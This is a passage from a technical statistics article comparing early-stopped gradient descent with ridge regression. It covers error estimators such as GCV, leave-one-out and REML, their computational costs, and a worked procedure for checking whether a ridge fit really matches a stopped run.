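They prove that the two limits differ at almost every stopping time, for any ratio of p to n. More data therefore does not remove the problem, although it is mild here when there are fewer features than examples.

A bad estimate of the error can still give a tolerable stopping time. With 6,000 features, GCV is lowest at t ≈ 0.54, where the true error is 4.30, about 4% above the minimum of 4.13 at t ≈ 1.4. The excess error is larger when the best time is late. Without noise, the best stopping time in this setting is infinite, but GCV is lowest at t ≈ 0.94, where the error is about 14% above the minimum.

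### Why the shortcut works for ridge

Suppose we remove example i, fit ridge to the rest, and then put the example back with its predicted label in place of the real one. The fit does not change, because the returned example already has zero error. The leave-one-out prediction therefore satisfies a linear equation that involves only the full fit, and solving it gives

leave-one-out residual = ordinary residual / (1 − H_ii)

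where H_ii is the weight of example i's own label in its fitted value. GCV replaces each H_ii by the average, df/n.

The same trick fails for gradient descent. The returned example has zero error at the final step, but the prediction was different at earlier steps, so the example would have changed the coefficients. The same problem appears in the exact penalty behind early stopping, which depends on X and therefore changes when a row is removed. Reproducing the leave-one-out run requires updating the returned label at every step to match the current prediction.

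Bellec and Tan (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for iterative algorithms in linear models*, estimate the error from all the residuals along the path, and their formula makes the mistake in GCV visible. For plain gradient descent from zero it reduces to

F_k = (y − Xb_k) + Σ_{j<k} a_{k−j} F_j, with a_m = (ε/n) Σ_i s_i(1 − εs_i)^{m−1}

and F_0 = y. The estimated error after k steps is ||F_k||²/n. The weights a_1 to a_k add up to df/n, so if we replace every earlier F_j by F_k, the solution is F_k = (y − Xb_k)/(1 − df/n). This is GCV. It treats the corrected residuals as if they had been the same throughout training. At t = 10 with 6,000 features, 1 − df/n is only 0.0066, so dividing by it magnifies any discrepancy about 150 times.

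Bellec and Tan prove that their estimate is accurate to order 1/√n for normally distributed features and a fixed number of steps. It also covers Nesterov's method and penalised problems. *Estimating Generalization Performance Along the Trajectory of Proximal SGD in Robust Regression* (2024) develops similar estimates for stochastic gradient descent.

Patil and colleagues' guarantee for leave-one-out allows a nonlinear true function and non-normal features, but assumes that the total training time is bounded. It holds for all steps at once, so the iterate with the lowest leave-one-out error is asymptotically as good as the best iterate. The individual leave-one-out errors also give prediction intervals. In a test with 2,500 examples, 5,000 features and heavy-tailed noise, the intervals' coverage was close to the intended level along the whole path.

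Running k steps of gradient descent for every omitted example takes about n³k operations when p is comparable to n. Patil and colleagues give an exact shortcut that takes on the order of n³ + n²k + nk² operations. For 3,000 examples and 1,000 steps, this is about 700 times fewer operations, ignoring constants. However, the shortcut requires a spectral decomposition of X, which they consider too computationally demanding for large problems.

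### Training time as a variance parameter

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference*, start from the normal prior under which gradient flow is the best estimate. In that model, the labels' variance in direction i is proportional to exp(ts_i), of which 1 part is noise and exp(ts_i) − 1 parts are signal. The stopping time is then an unknown parameter of the variances, and restricted maximum likelihood (REML), a standard method for estimating variances, can choose it. The method minimises

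n log Σ_i w_i² exp(−ts_i) + t Σ_i s_i

where the sums run over all n directions of the label vector, including those with s_i = 0. This function is convex in t, and it needs neither σ² nor a validation set. At the minimum, w_i² exp(−ts_i) is uncorrelated with s_i across directions. Before that point the strong directions still have too much left to fit, and after it they have too little.

Yao, Wang and colleagues prove that the ratio of the REML-stopped model's prediction error to the lowest error on the path tends to 1 under conditions that require nearly all of the signal to lie in directions whose eigenvalues are far above the average. The error in this theorem includes the noise in new labels, so the ratio can be close to 1 even when the error without that noise is several times its minimum. In the small example, REML stops at t ≈ 3.4, where the error including noise is 1.029, about 2%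 above the 1.006 at the best time. Without the noise, the error is 0.029 instead of 0.0064, more than four times as large.

They found similar behaviour in simulations that trained wide neural networks on 1,000 examples from three known functions, using a fixed kernel to approximate the training. The best stopping time was between 3.7 and 8.9 times the REML time. Stopping at the REML time still gave test errors of 0.138, 0.146 and 0.821, slightly below the 0.139, 0.149 and 0.827 from using a third of the data as a validation set. REML took about 80 seconds or less per case, while validation took nearly 10,000 seconds.

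They also predicted four clinical traits from blood proteins in the UK Biobank, a large health database, and the test errors again differed only in the third decimal place. These comparisons show that REML can replace validation and takes little computation, but they don't show that it finds the best stopping time.

When the signal is isotropic, the labels' variance grows linearly with s_i, not exponentially, so REML's model is wrong. In the simulation with 6,000 features, REML would stop at t ≈ 0.42, with an error of 4.40 against a best value of 4.13. Stark and Steinberger's estimator of λ is more natural for such signals.

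### One training run or a whole ridge path

One gradient descent run produces a fit for every stopping time up to the end of the run. Raskutti and colleagues count about n² operations per step for a kernel method, compared with n³ for each new ridge strength. Whether early stopping takes less computation depends on how many steps the run needs. With a step size of 1/s₁, reaching time t takes ts₁ steps, or s₁/λ under the usual calibration t = 1/λ.

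Take 10,000 examples and 10,000 features. The operation counts are approximate.

| Computation | Operations |
| --- | --- |
| Gradient descent, s₁/λ = 1,000 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| One ridge fit | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| Eigendecomposition, then any number of λ or t values | 10¹³ |
| 100 separate ridge fits | 3.4 × 10¹³ |
| Gradient descent, s₁/λ = 1,000,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |

If the best λ is more than a few thousand times smaller than the largest eigenvalue, a single ridge fit takes less work than the gradient run. Once the eigendecomposition is available, both paths take almost no further computation, so computing time is no longer a reason to prefer either.

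The selection rule also affects how much of the path must be computed. The discrepancy principle can end a run as soon as its condition holds, while held-out error, SURE and leave-one-out require continuing past the minimum to recognise it. *EarlyStopping* (2025), which describes a Python package, observes that computing the full path of estimates goes against the idea of iterative estimation.

### Checking a claimed equivalence

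The following check applies when someone has replaced a stopped run with a ridge fit or reports that the two are equivalent. It requires the training data, the stopping time and the penalty.

1. Convert both settings to t and λ, and compute the eigenvalues of X'X/n from the design matrix that was actually used. If there are too many features for a full decomposition, compute the leading eigenvalues and get the sum of the rest from the mean squared length of the rows.
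2. Mark 1/t and λ on the spectrum. If they are far apart, look for a units error first.
3. Count the eigenvalues between about 0.3/t and 10/t. Under λ = 1/t, the shrinkage factors differ by less than 0.03 below this range and by less than 0.1 above it. (The range of 0.44/t to 19/t given earlier is for a tolerance of 0.05 on both sides.)
4. Estimate the signal in each group by summing w_i²/n − σ²/n.
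5. Multiply the difference between the two shrinkage factors by w_i to get the difference in fitted values along each direction, and see where it is large.

Suppose training in the small example stopped at t = 20, and someone then entered 1/t = 0.05 as the penalty weight α in software that minimises ||y − Xb||² + α||b||². The ridge strength would be 0.05/500 = 0.0001, 500 times too small. The table compares this fit with ridge at λ = 1/t and λ = 0.02. Its error row assumes no signal in the weak directions.

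| | Stopped at t = 20 | Ridge, λ = 0.0001 | Ridge, λ = 0.05 | Ridge, λ = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept at s = 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Kept at s = 1.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.987 |
| Kept at s = 0.1 | 0.865 | 0.999 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Kept at s = 0.004 | 0.077 | 0.976 | 0.074 | 0.167 |
| Training error | 0.992 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.986 |
| Coefficient length | 1.36 | 3.52 | 1.27 | 1.42 |
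| Mean squared difference from stopped fit | 0 | 0.036 | 0.0034 | 0.0006 |
| In-sample prediction error | 0.0066 | 0.044 | 0.012 | 0.0080 |

One eigenvalue, 0.1, lies between 0.3/t = 0.015 and 10/t = 0.5. With the correct units, its direction accounts for more than half of the squared difference between the fits. That direction also contains real signal, so ridge at λ = 1/t has nearly twice the error of the stopped run. Lowering λ to 0.02 removes most of the extra error.

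The fit with λ = 0.0001 would be the more accurate one if the weak directions contained more than about 0.044 of signal. The estimate from step 4 is 0.004 with a standard error of 0.013, so a signal that large is unlikely.

Each kind of failure leaves a different trace:

- **Training error too low.** The faulty ridge fit has a training error of 0.954 where the stopped run has 0.992. The difference looks small because most of the noise lies outside the span of the features. It is nearly all of the noise that a 23-feature model can absorb.
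- **Coefficients too long.** The faulty vector is 2.6 times as long as the stopped one, and most of its squared length lies in the 20 weak directions. This is usually the easiest sign to spot, since small eigenvalues turn a little fitted noise into large coefficients.
- **Strong directions shrunk.** At λ = 0.05, the training error is slightly too high and the coefficients are slightly too short. The fitted values are a few percent too small along directions that the stopped run fits completely.
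- **Gap closed by sampling noise.** Here the settings may be correct while the spectrum is not what someone assumed. Replace the 20 weak features by 20,000, each still with a population eigenvalue of 0.004. Their total variance of 80 spreads over about 500 sample eigenvalues between 0.11 and 0.21, all of them inside the range of disagreement. The stopped run now keeps about 96% of the fit in those directions and ridge at λ = 0.05 about 76%. Both training errors fall far below the noise variance, to less than 1% of it for the stopped run and about 6% for ridge.

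One can detect a closed gap by recomputing the spectrum on half of the examples. Eigenvalues that reflect the population stay about the same, while those that come from a long tail of weak features roughly double, in this case from 0.16 to 0.32.
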